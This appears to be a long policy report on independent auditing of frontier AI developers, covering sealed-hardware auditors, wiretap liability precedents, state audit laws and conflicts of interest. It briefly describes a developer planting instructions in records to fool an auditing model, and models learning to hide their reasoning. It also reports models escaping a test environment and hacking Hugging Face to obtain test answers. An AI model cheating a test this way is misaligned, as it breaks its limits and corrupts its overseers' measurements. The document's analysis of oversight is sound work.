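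### A sealed computer that answers agreed questions

A neutral firm can pass only the agreed evidence to the auditor, but its own staff can see everything, which is also a drawback of a TTP with an external system. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would replace the firm's staff with a computer.

The computer runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The machine's owner can't read what is in its memory, and the hardware signs a measurement of the program it is running, so an outsider can check that nobody has changed the program. The process has four steps:

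1. The developer and the auditor write a plan that fixes the data, the question and the form of the answer, and both sign it.
2. The developer encrypts the data so that only the sealed computer can read it.
3. The language model inside reads the data and answers the question.
4. The computer releases the answer and nothing else.

In one of the proposal's examples, the auditor checks whether a developer is training a model on its own written reasoning. Developers have reason to avoid this because it could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. The sealed computer could check the training records each week and release a yes or a no, which would give the auditor 52 bits of information a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so these answers could not carry enough information to steal it.

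If the computer raises a false alarm, the developer can appeal. For example, it might use a second agreed question to show that what looked like a public figure's name was the internal name of a product. A public log records each rejected appeal, so people can see if a developer keeps trying new excuses. Because false alarms are fairly easy to correct, the proposal suggests deliberately making the system oversensitive. That should reduce the number of real faults it misses, but appeals won't correct the remaining misses, because nobody will appeal when the computer wrongly answers "no".

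The proposal's main limit is that the computer can answer only the questions somebody thought to ask. Finding no problem in one training run doesn't rule out problems in another run whose records never reached the computer. The proposal therefore keeps a human auditor, who first gets broad access to the company, works out which questions are worth asking, and returns regularly to check that the sealed computer is still connected to the right systems. The computer could make the auditor's visits shorter and less frequent, but it couldn't replace them.

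The developer also supplies the data. A reader commenting on the post about *Auditor in a box* objected that the developer could easily tamper with the data, and asked whether the computer should query the data center directly. That would make cheating harder, but it would also give the computer a standing connection to some of the developer's most sensitive systems, which brings back Landau's objection. The limit on the computer's output would still apply, but an attacker might use the connection to get into those systems.

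A dishonest developer could try to fool the language model instead. Because the model is open-source, the developer can test instructions on its own copy until one produces a clean answer, then hide that instruction in the records. The proposed defenses are to choose at random among several models, so that the trick would have to work on all of them, and to let each side add a secret filter to catch such instructions.

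The hardware also has weaknesses. Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from sealed processors by observing them from outside. Charnock and colleagues think secure computing tools of this kind must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. The working prototype is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a strong motive has tried to break it.

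Even a perfect sealed computer could not start without a signed plan. No judge could overrule the developer, so it could refuse to sign any plan that contained an awkward question. The auditor could then only report the refusal, unless a contract or law gave it more power.

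## Who answers when the outsider fails

Suppose a TTP's technician mistypes a network address, and for 30 days the FBI receives the internet traffic of a suspect's neighbor and none of the suspect's. The carrier may have violated CALEA because it didn't deliver the wiretap. Somebody may also owe the neighbor money for the loss of her privacy, though everyone involved was trying to obey a court order, which may protect them if she sues.

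A duty to comply, liability for harm and immunity for helping are legally separate, and they don't all apply to the same people. Because the word "accountability" covers all three, it's easy to carry the wrong one over from wiretaps to AI audits.

### Enforcing the carrier's duty

Only the carrier is required to deliver the wiretap, and police who receive nothing can go back to court. The judge who authorized the wiretap can order the carrier to comply at once, and the Attorney General can ask a federal district court for a similar order. Under the U.S. Code, the court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues after its order. A carrier that failed to comply for 30 days after the order could owe up to $300,000. A carrier that repaired its system before a judge ordered it to would owe no penalty under this provision, even if the failure had already ruined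 an investigation.

The U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* section allows a court to issue an order only if the police had no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities, and compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. In setting a penalty, the court considers the carrier's good faith, its ability to pay and how much it was to blame. A carrier that had checked its TTP carefully would still have broken the law, but it might therefore get a smaller penalty.

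The FCC can act earlier than a court. Telephone and internet companies argued in 2006 that only the courts could enforce CALEA, and the FCC disagreed. It reasoned that a court case would typically follow a failed wiretap, whereas the commission could pursue an unprepared carrier before any wiretap order arrived. It can impose fines and issue cease-and-desist orders. This helps when a carrier's wiretap capability stays broken for ten years because no wiretap order arrives, though somebody still has to discover the fault.

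Courts can also penalize equipment manufacturers and providers of "telecommunications support services", and the FCC claims authority over both groups. Whether these powers extend to a TTP depends on whether it provides such services. The U.S. Code defines them as products, software or services that a carrier uses for its network's internal signaling or switching. A TTP copies traffic for the police without routing anybody's calls, so the better reading excludes most TTPs, as the Department of Justice assumed in 2004. A TTP whose software ran inside the carrier's own switch would have a weaker argument for being excluded.

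### The neighbor's lawsuit

The neighbor has to rely on another law, the federal ban on wiretapping. Anyone who intentionally intercepts communications without authority can go to prison for up to five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the law, puts the maximum fine at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization.

Victims can also sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Recovery of civil damages authorized* section, a court may award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger. The fixed sum is $10,000, or $100 a day for wiretaps longer than 100 days. For a 30-day wiretap, the neighbor could ask for $10,000, plus her lawyer's fees and, in a bad enough case, punitive damages. She has two years to sue from when she could first have discovered the violation.

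She can bring this claim against any person or entity that broke the law, except the United States. So although a TTP owes nothing under CALEA, it can still be sued for wiretapping. A carrier can also require the TTP by contract to reimburse it for fines and damages, but the duty stays with the carrier.

One of the two rules that protect people who help with lawful wiretaps is in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). It bars lawsuits against a communications provider, its employees or agents, or any "other specified person" for giving assistance "in accordance with the terms of a court order". The statute doesn't mention trusted third parties. A firm that a carrier hires to carry out orders on its instructions is very likely the carrier's agent, although a court might examine how much control the carrier had. A judge could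 remove most of the doubt by naming the trusted third party in the order.

The other rule makes good-faith reliance on a court order a "complete defense" to civil and criminal claims. This defense isn't limited to carriers and their agents, so a TTP can use it even if a court decides the TTP was an independent business.

The two rules apply differently to the mistyped address. The judge's order named the suspect, so tapping the neighbor fell outside its terms and the first rule doesn't protect the TTP. The TTP would argue that it relied on the order in good faith and never intended to tap the neighbor. If the court agreed, the neighbor would get nothing, although she had done nothing wrong. A technician who tapped her out of curiosity would have no defense under either rule.

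The usual justification for wiretap immunity is that a judge reviewed the evidence and ordered the carrier to assist, so it would be unfair to hold the carrier liable if the judge was mistaken. An AI developer decides for itself to release a model, usually for profit. Wiretap immunity is therefore a poor precedent for protecting developers, though it may be a better one for protecting auditors.

### What developers owe in law

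Congress told carriers what they must be able to do long before the FCC let them hire others to do it. For retained responsibility to work in AI, developers likewise need a legal duty of their own. As of December 2026, no American law yet in effect requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit.

| Measure | What it requires on outside assessment | Must an outsider audit the company? |
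|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer evaluates its most powerful models and may do so itself; the AI Office can send its own experts | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it have outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes how it uses outsiders and how far they took part | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No |
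| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | A yearly audit by an independent third party | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets criteria for auditors and registers them | No |
| White House accord | The developer hires an external auditor | Promised, but not required by law |

The European code goes furthest among the measures that already apply, but it concerns models. A developer that signs the code agrees to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few people are qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

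California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the developer's report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York first passed an audit requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But the law firm Latham & Watkins finds nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in either California's law or New York's, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

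SB 53 does let a developer create a legal duty for itself, because it imposes penalties of up to $1 million per violation on large developers that break their own published frameworks. If one of the accord's signatories wrote into its framework that an independent auditor would examine its controls every year, California's attorney general could enforce that promise, which is only "morally binding" under the accord. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

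### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in early July 2026. That month, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley sees the act as part of a broader shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

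The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out a detailed audit requirement for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that learned to build equally capable models with fewer operations than that could avoid the audit.

The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework. The report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's method. It also lists everyone who took part, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The accord's intended audience, a board committee, is much narrower.

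Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. An audit at the second AI Assurance Level costs $1 million or more, so a developer that cared only about money might find it as cheap to skip its first audit as to pay for one. For a developer at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum first fine would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Embarrassment and the higher penalty for a second violation will probably do more than the first fine to make developers comply.

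The amendment also lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if Illinois officials decide that it sets equivalent requirements, including an independent audit. Failing to meet the federal standard would then count as a violation in Illinois. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

A federal audit duty is still only a proposal. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license the outside bodies that large developers hire to audit them. A Virginia law requires officials to study a similar system.

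### What an auditor risks

When a developer hires an auditor, most of the auditor's legal risk comes from the contract. If an auditor loses a laptop containing prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the developer can sue for breach of confidentiality, and the loss could be far more than the auditor can pay. A nonprofit with $5 million can't compensate a developer for the theft of a model that cost $1 billion to train, and it would be unwise to sign a contract promising to. The two sides will probably agree to cap the auditor's liability. The developer will bear the rest of the loss, so it has a fair reason to insist on strict security.

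An auditor can also be negligent, which means taking less care than a competent professional would. Missing a fault doesn't by itself prove negligence. Suppose an auditor tests a filter for questions about explosives only in English, and a criminal gets past it in Zulu. The developer would have to show that a competent auditor would have tried other languages. The Illinois amendment calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But few such standards exist for frontier AI, so each side would hire experts to tell the court what they think the standards are.

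The developer is poorly placed to sue, because it built the filter and knows more about it than the auditor does. If its own engineers also forgot about other languages, a court may find the developer mostly to blame for its own loss.

The strongest grievance may belong to someone outside the contract, such as an investor who bought shares or a business that chose a model because of a clean audit. Financial auditors faced this problem a century ago.

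In February 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Company certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer in New York. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet gave Stern a net worth of over $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 that customers supposedly owed for sales that had never happened. Ultramares, which had relied on the balance sheet when it lent Stern money, lost much of that money when Stern went bankrupt the following January. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for Touche's negligence.

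In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court decided that Ultramares could not recover from the accounting firm Touche for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that otherwise a careless slip might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Touche knew somebody would rely on its work, but it didn't know who, for how much or for how long.

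The same reasoning fits AI audits well. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and misses a fault that costs each of 100 million customers $10. The total loss is $1 billion, a thousand times the fee. Few firms would accept the work if they were liable for losses like that, and fewer insurers would cover them. A rule like *Ultramares* also makes publishing an audit safer for the auditor. Without one, every reader would be a possible plaintiff, and auditors would have reason to resist the kind of publication that Illinois requires.

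But the court still let strangers sue auditors for fraud, which includes certifying something the auditor does not really believe. Cardozo added that gross carelessness can be evidence of fraud, and the court allowed a new trial on the fraud claim.

An auditor can also owe a duty to a particular reader. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), the same court had held a firm of public weighers liable to a buyer of beans. The seller had hired the weighers, but their certificate was meant to tell the buyer how much to pay. An AI audit written to help a named insurer decide whether to cover a developer would be much like that certificate, while a summary posted on the developer's website would be more like Stern's balance sheet. American courts have since drawn the line in different places. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's supreme court decided that people whom an auditor intended to influence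 can sue for negligent misrepresentation, but that other readers generally cannot sue for carelessness.

All of these cases involved financial losses, and courts are often more generous to people with physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, though she had no contract with it. An auditor who lets a developer advertise that its model is "independently verified as safe" has done something similar. If a customer then takes a dangerous dose of a drug on the model's advice, *Ultramares* may not protect the auditor much. An auditor worried about this liability should control how the developer uses its name and state prominently what the audit did not cover.

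### "Our auditor passed us"

Developers will be sued more often than auditors, because they made the model and have more money. For example, a developer might get a clean audit in January, and its model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers in June. If the hospital sued, the developer's lawyers would cite the auditor's report as a defense.

Under CALEA, a carrier cannot defend itself by blaming its TTP, and under the same rule a developer could not blame its auditor. The rule is strict, but Congress defined the carrier's duty by its result. The rule would also work well for a developer with an equally definite duty, such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours or running a test it had promised. If the auditor mistakenly believed the developer had sent the report, that would not excuse the developer's failure to send it.

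The hospital's claim is different because it is an ordinary negligence case, in which the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Hiring a good auditor and fixing what it found is part of taking care, so it would be odd to stop the jury from hearing about it. Letting the report decide the case would also be odd, since a developer can take care over its audit and still be careless in the following months.

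California chose a position between the two in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The clean report's relevance should depend on the audit. The hospital's lawyers would ask whether the auditor examined the filter that failed, and whether customers were still using the same version in June. They would also ask what the developer had told the auditor, especially if the audit was at the lowest AI Assurance Level. If an engineer had reported the weakness in December and the developer hid this from the auditor, the clean report would show only that the developer had succeeded in hiding it.

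In Illinois, a report can help a developer in another way. The amendment forbids a developer from making materially false statements about its handling of catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that repeated its auditor's honest mistake might therefore escape a penalty. The exception applies only to statements, so it would not excuse a developer that had failed to follow its framework.

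### A safe harbor for certified developers

SB 813 was originally much more favorable to developers. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025 would have had private bodies certify AI systems, and certification could have helped protect a developer in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

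Supporters of this kind of safe harbor have a good case. Where audits are voluntary, developers need a reason to volunteer, and protection from lawsuits is a stronger reason than a badge for their website. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do, whereas under ordinary negligence law they learn whether their precautions were adequate only when a jury decides, perhaps three years after they chose them. The jurors may know nothing about AI, while a certifying body could employ people who do and could raise its standards every few months. Uncertainty about liability is especially hard on small companies, which can't afford to lose even one large case.

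CALEA's technical safe harbor is a limited precedent for deciding who is responsible when an outsider fails. A carrier that follows an industry standard has met its duty to be able to carry out wiretaps, but this protects it only from complaints about its capability. It would not protect the carrier from a claim by a neighbor whose traffic the FBI received by mistake.

The main objection is that a safe harbor weakens the developer's reason to fix problems that its auditor missed. Suppose that after certification a developer discovers such a problem, which has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm and would cost $5 million to repair. With full liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million in damages if it does nothing, so it makes the repair. With complete immunity, it expects to pay no damages, so it has no financial reason to make the repair.

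A weaker safe harbor would only make courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let victims try to prove otherwise. In the same example, if victims could overcome the presumption half the time, the developer would expect to pay $10 million and would still make the repair. If they succeeded only one time in ten, it would expect to pay $2 million and would skip the repair. The developer's decision therefore depends heavily on how hard the presumption is to overcome, which nobody can know until courts have decided some cases. Victims would also need evidence of what the developer knew, and most of it is in the developer's own files.

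A certificate, like any audit, can quickly go out of date. A certificate that can defeat a billion-dollar lawsuit is also worth a lot of money, which puts pressure on its issuers.

Careful drafting could reduce these dangers. The protection could exclude any fault the developer knew about or had hidden from the auditor, and it could end when the developer made a significant change to the system. It could apply only to punitive damages, so victims would still recover their actual losses. But each condition would make the safe harbor less attractive to developers, and it was created to attract them.

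The final version of SB 813 has no safe harbor. It doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or make anyone liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared a separate set of rules for California. Without the safe harbor, a developer's main legal reason to pay for one of these audits is that the report might help a little in court.

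### Protection for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of safe harbor, in which governments and developers would protect good-faith safety research and auditing as long as auditors follow established best practices. They add that the protection must not leave a "liability gap".

An auditor needs some protection because good testing can look like misconduct. To find out whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, an auditor has to try to get past its safeguards. The developer's terms of use may forbid that, and if the test reaches other computer systems, a prosecutor might see a violation of hacking laws. A good contract can address most of these risks when the developer has hired the auditor. A researcher working without the developer's permission has no such contract, and a developer that disliked the findings could threaten to sue.

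Wiretap immunity is a useful model here. The law protects a TTP from liability for doing what the order authorizes, but not for going further. A safe harbor for auditors could likewise cover tests within an agreed or published plan. It should not cover leaking the results or signing a report about tests that nobody ran.

If the law protected both the developer and the auditor, the hospital would be left to pay for the break-in, even though each protection might seem reasonable alone. When the hospital sued, the developer would rely on its certificate and the auditor would rely on its safe harbor. If the law protects auditors from most claims by strangers, as *Ultramares* does for financial losses, that is a strong reason to keep the developer fully liable.

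Somebody also has to be able to pay. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to have explicit coverage. Two of the paper's authors work for an AI insurance company, which could gain from the coverage requirement. The requirement is still sensible, because a right to sue is worth little against a company with no money, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reasons to ask what an audit found.

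For a small auditor that could never pay a large judgment, losing the right to work may be a better deterrent than a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program with real powers to hold auditors to account. SB 813 takes a step in this direction by requiring a state agency to write procedures, by January 1, 2028, for suspending or removing the verification organizations it designates. The grounds it must consider include misleading audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The FCC has no such power over a TTP. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That ban starts on January 1, 2029, two years after the first auditors hired under the accord are likely to start work.

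## Conflicts of interest: who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

A state registry can keep bad auditors out of the market, but each developer still picks an auditor from it, agrees the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm. The FCC left the same decisions to carriers in 2006, when it let them use trusted third parties (TTPs) for wiretaps. That was reasonable because a carrier gains almost nothing from a TTP that does its job badly, whereas a developer can gain a great deal from a bad auditor.

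### Why the FCC could leave the choice to carriers

A carrier wants its TTP to deliver exactly what the judge authorized, because the police can complain if they get too little and a subscriber can sue if they get too much. The TTP wants the same result, since it sells one service to many carriers and would lose their business if it became known for botching wiretaps. The carrier's power to dismiss the TTP therefore encourages better work.

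Price is the main thing that can undermine this arrangement. A carrier that expects one wiretap order in ten years may hire the cheapest TTP it can find and hope the order never comes. Ownership can matter too, since a TTP owned by the police would have a reason to deliver more than the order authorizes. But the carrier does not want the wiretap to go wrong in either case.

### VeriSign's two businesses

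A TTP may have conflicting interests if it also sells something else. VeriSign sold carriers its NetDiscovery wiretap service, and it also sold the certificates that secure web traffic. In February 2005 it was bidding to keep its contract to run the .net internet domain. In their letter *VeriSign and Conflicts of Interest* (2005), Ian Grigg and Adam Shostack asked ICANN, which awards such contracts, to give VeriSign no more of them until it had sold off NetDiscovery.

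A website uses a certificate to prove its identity. When a customer connects to her bank, her browser checks that a company on its list of trusted issuers has signed the bank's certificate and then encrypts the connection. VeriSign's certificate business served about 42 percent of secure web servers, according to the letter. Grigg and Shostack feared that a court could order VeriSign to issue a false certificate in the name of a bank with a .net address. VeriSign could then change the .net records so that the customer's browser reached a computer run by the police. The browser would accept the false certificate, and the police could read everything she sent before passing it on to the real bank.

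The letter described what VeriSign could do, but gave no example of VeriSign doing it. A court could also send such an order to a certificate company with no wiretap business, so selling NetDiscovery would have removed VeriSign's reason to cooperate willingly, but not the danger. A company that sells only certificates loses customers if it forges one, whereas a company that also sells wiretaps may gain customers by making more traffic readable. Grigg's blog post, also called *VeriSign and Conflicts of Interest* (2005), described VeriSign as "serving two masters". The objection was right about VeriSign's incentives, but the proposed remedy was only partial. ICANN let VeriSign keep .net.

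The FCC's order, issued fifteen months after the letter, set no conditions on a TTP's other businesses. The FCC relied on the carrier to choose well, but the carrier had no particular reason to protect the bank or its customer from VeriSign. An AI auditor could have a similar conflict. A consulting firm that audits a developer's model and also helps businesses install that model would lose consulting work if it reported that the model was unsafe.

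### How honest auditors become lenient

Even an auditor that sells no other services has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses it, because the developer wants a clean report. This can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose some honest audit firms give companies the benefit of the doubt more often than others. Developers learn which firms those are and hire them, so the stricter firms lose business. After a few years, most of the remaining auditors are lenient.

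The prospect of losing a client makes this worse. An auditor with three clients that each pay $1 million a year would lose a third of its income if one of them left. The auditor would know this, so it would feel pressure to keep the developer happy even if the developer never made a threat.

A developer can also influence an auditor it doesn't pay, by deciding what the auditor may examine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. METR, which says it takes no funding from frontier developers, investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the scope METR agreed with OpenAI excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." On the same day as METR's report, OpenAI published its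 own analysis of the training, which METR's investigators had not checked, and admitted that training had reinforced the models' cheating.

Personal ties are also common. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the investigation's leaders is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging models. Both points are true and explain why the ties exist, but they don't make the ties harmless.

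Many of the same people own shares. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of privately held developers may be unable to sell theirs at short notice, and that an auditor may own a small part of several developers through an ordinary index fund. Such a fund is unlikely to affect an auditor's judgment much, but a large holding in one developer could make the auditor too lenient with that company or too harsh on its rivals.

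### Hadfield's objection and the gap in it

Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known recent case against leaving safety judgments to developers. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), they pointed out that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They compared AI developers with drug companies, which don't have the final say on their own trials, and with public companies, which "don't decide whether their own financial statements deserve a clean audit."

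The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because public companies choose and pay their auditors. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, under which licensed private organizations would judge developers' safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under this bill and others like it, developers would typically select and pay these organizations.

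Freedman also has an interest in the outcome. He runs Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, and the state Senate Judiciary Committee said Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying bodies that an earlier version of the bill would have created.

Licensing would be Hadfield's answer to the conflict of interest that arises when developers hire their own auditors. In the system Hadfield has developed, developers pay for private oversight, but the government licenses the overseers and holds them to the results it wants, so a lenient overseer could lose its license. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) also warn against relying too heavily on industry for technical standards, because decisions about values belong to people who are accountable to the public. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

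That would be a strong deterrent if the government could tell which overseers were lenient. Otherwise, a license would mostly make a bad report look more credible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Indian state of Gujarat has tried licensing auditors whom companies choose and pay, and researchers have measured how well it worked.

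### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator certified each audit team and recertified it every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

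These rules are sensible, but they failed. The plant still chose and paid the auditor, and auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants, 233 in all, for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

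- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

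The researchers also sent the colleges to repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so that they could compare the two groups. At those plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than ones far below it. The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

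Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the difference remained in comparisons of the same firm's work under each set. The new rules therefore seem to have changed how auditors behaved, even without attracting more honest ones.

The higher fee cannot be the whole explanation either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more, but the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit could have taken the higher fee and invented the readings. The repeat visits made that riskier, and an auditor caught doing it might have lost well-paid work the following year.

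Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants also had the most to lose from an accurate report.

### From 473 plants to six developers

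Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, they could not tell how much each part contributed. They had reasons to think the parts depended on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can win business through a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor who earns too little to cover the cost of the measurements may not take them. A government that copied the random assignment but left out the repeat visits would be using a scheme the experiment did not test.

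The largest obstacle to using the same method for AI is measurement. Anybody with the right equipment can repeat a sulfur dioxide reading, but two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors for accuracy is hard without knowing the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical workaround, which amounts to planting a fault and seeing whether the auditor reports it.

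Gujarat also had a regulator that received every report and could order a plant closed or have its electricity cut off. Under the accord, the report goes to a committee of the developer's own board, so more honest reports might affect the developer's behavior less than they affected the plants'.

With 34 to 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants, it was hard for any plant to build a relationship in advance with the auditor it would get. Six developers would soon know every qualified auditor personally. Six is also too few for a useful experiment, because one with three developers in each group could easily miss a serious problem. If ordinary AI audits wrongly passed developers 29 percent of the time, there would still be about a 36 percent chance that three audits included no false passes.

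Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but some of the differences suggest the problem could be worse in AI. A lenient auditor in Gujarat was protecting a few hundred dollars in fees, while an AI auditor could be protecting $1 million a year and the chance of a well-paid job with the client.

Credit rating is a closer match in this respect, because large companies buy ratings that affect how investors see them. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

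### Disclosure, bans and waiting periods

The easiest remedy is to make the auditor disclose its ties and the limits on its work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written a standard for this called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers who the evaluator is, what the assessment includes, how the developer limited access and what restrictions apply to publication. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows principles that expand on AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers.

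Disclosure works best against limits on access. A reader who knows that METR did not examine how the cheating arose in training will not take its report as evidence on that question. Disclosure does less to counter biased selection. In Gujarat, audits stayed unreliable even though the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the experiment that they were.

Disclosure would be more useful if it also covered dismissals. When an American public company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change and report certain disagreements with the former auditor. An AI developer could promise to do the same, and to let the departing auditor publish a reply. The developer could still dismiss a strict auditor, but the dismissal would be public.

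Banning auditors from selling other services to their clients deals with a conflict like VeriSign's. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law has restricted what else auditors may sell to the public companies they audit. In AI, the most important case would be a firm that earns, say, $5 million a year running a developer's safety tests and another $1 million auditing whether those tests are any good. It would be judging its own work, and it could lose the larger contract if its report was unfavorable. The ban would also have to cover subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lead auditor could be a front for another firm that does all the work.

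Such a ban should apply only to services for the company being audited. Auditors need other customers, since a firm with twenty clients can survive losing one. Brundage and colleagues write that an auditor could more easily stay under a limit on how much it depends on one client if it also worked for companies outside frontier AI or did other kinds of work.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. As a bill in 2025, AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, included a restriction based on whether the company had employed the auditor in the 12 months before the audit (California Legislature, 2025). The bill also barred auditors from examining a company in which they had a financial interest, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Any such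 ban has to exempt the audit fee, which may be the auditor's largest financial interest in the company.

A one-year waiting period is long enough for a former employee's knowledge of a developer's systems to go out of date, but probably not for her friendships there to end. Little is lost if the rule covers only her former employer, because she can spend the year auditing the other five companies. Barring her from all auditing for a year would be much harder to justify while so few people can do the work. For an auditor who hopes to join a developer later, a waiting period postpones the reward, which would matter more to someone planning to change jobs next month than to someone planning years ahead.

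### A term the developer can't cut short

A fixed-term contract that the developer cannot cancel over a finding it dislikes protects the auditor from dismissal until the term ends. Under a three-year contract, the auditor can deliver bad news in the first year and still expect its fee in the second. The developer could also pay in advance. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies required payment up front, which made it harder for a company to pay only if it liked its rating.

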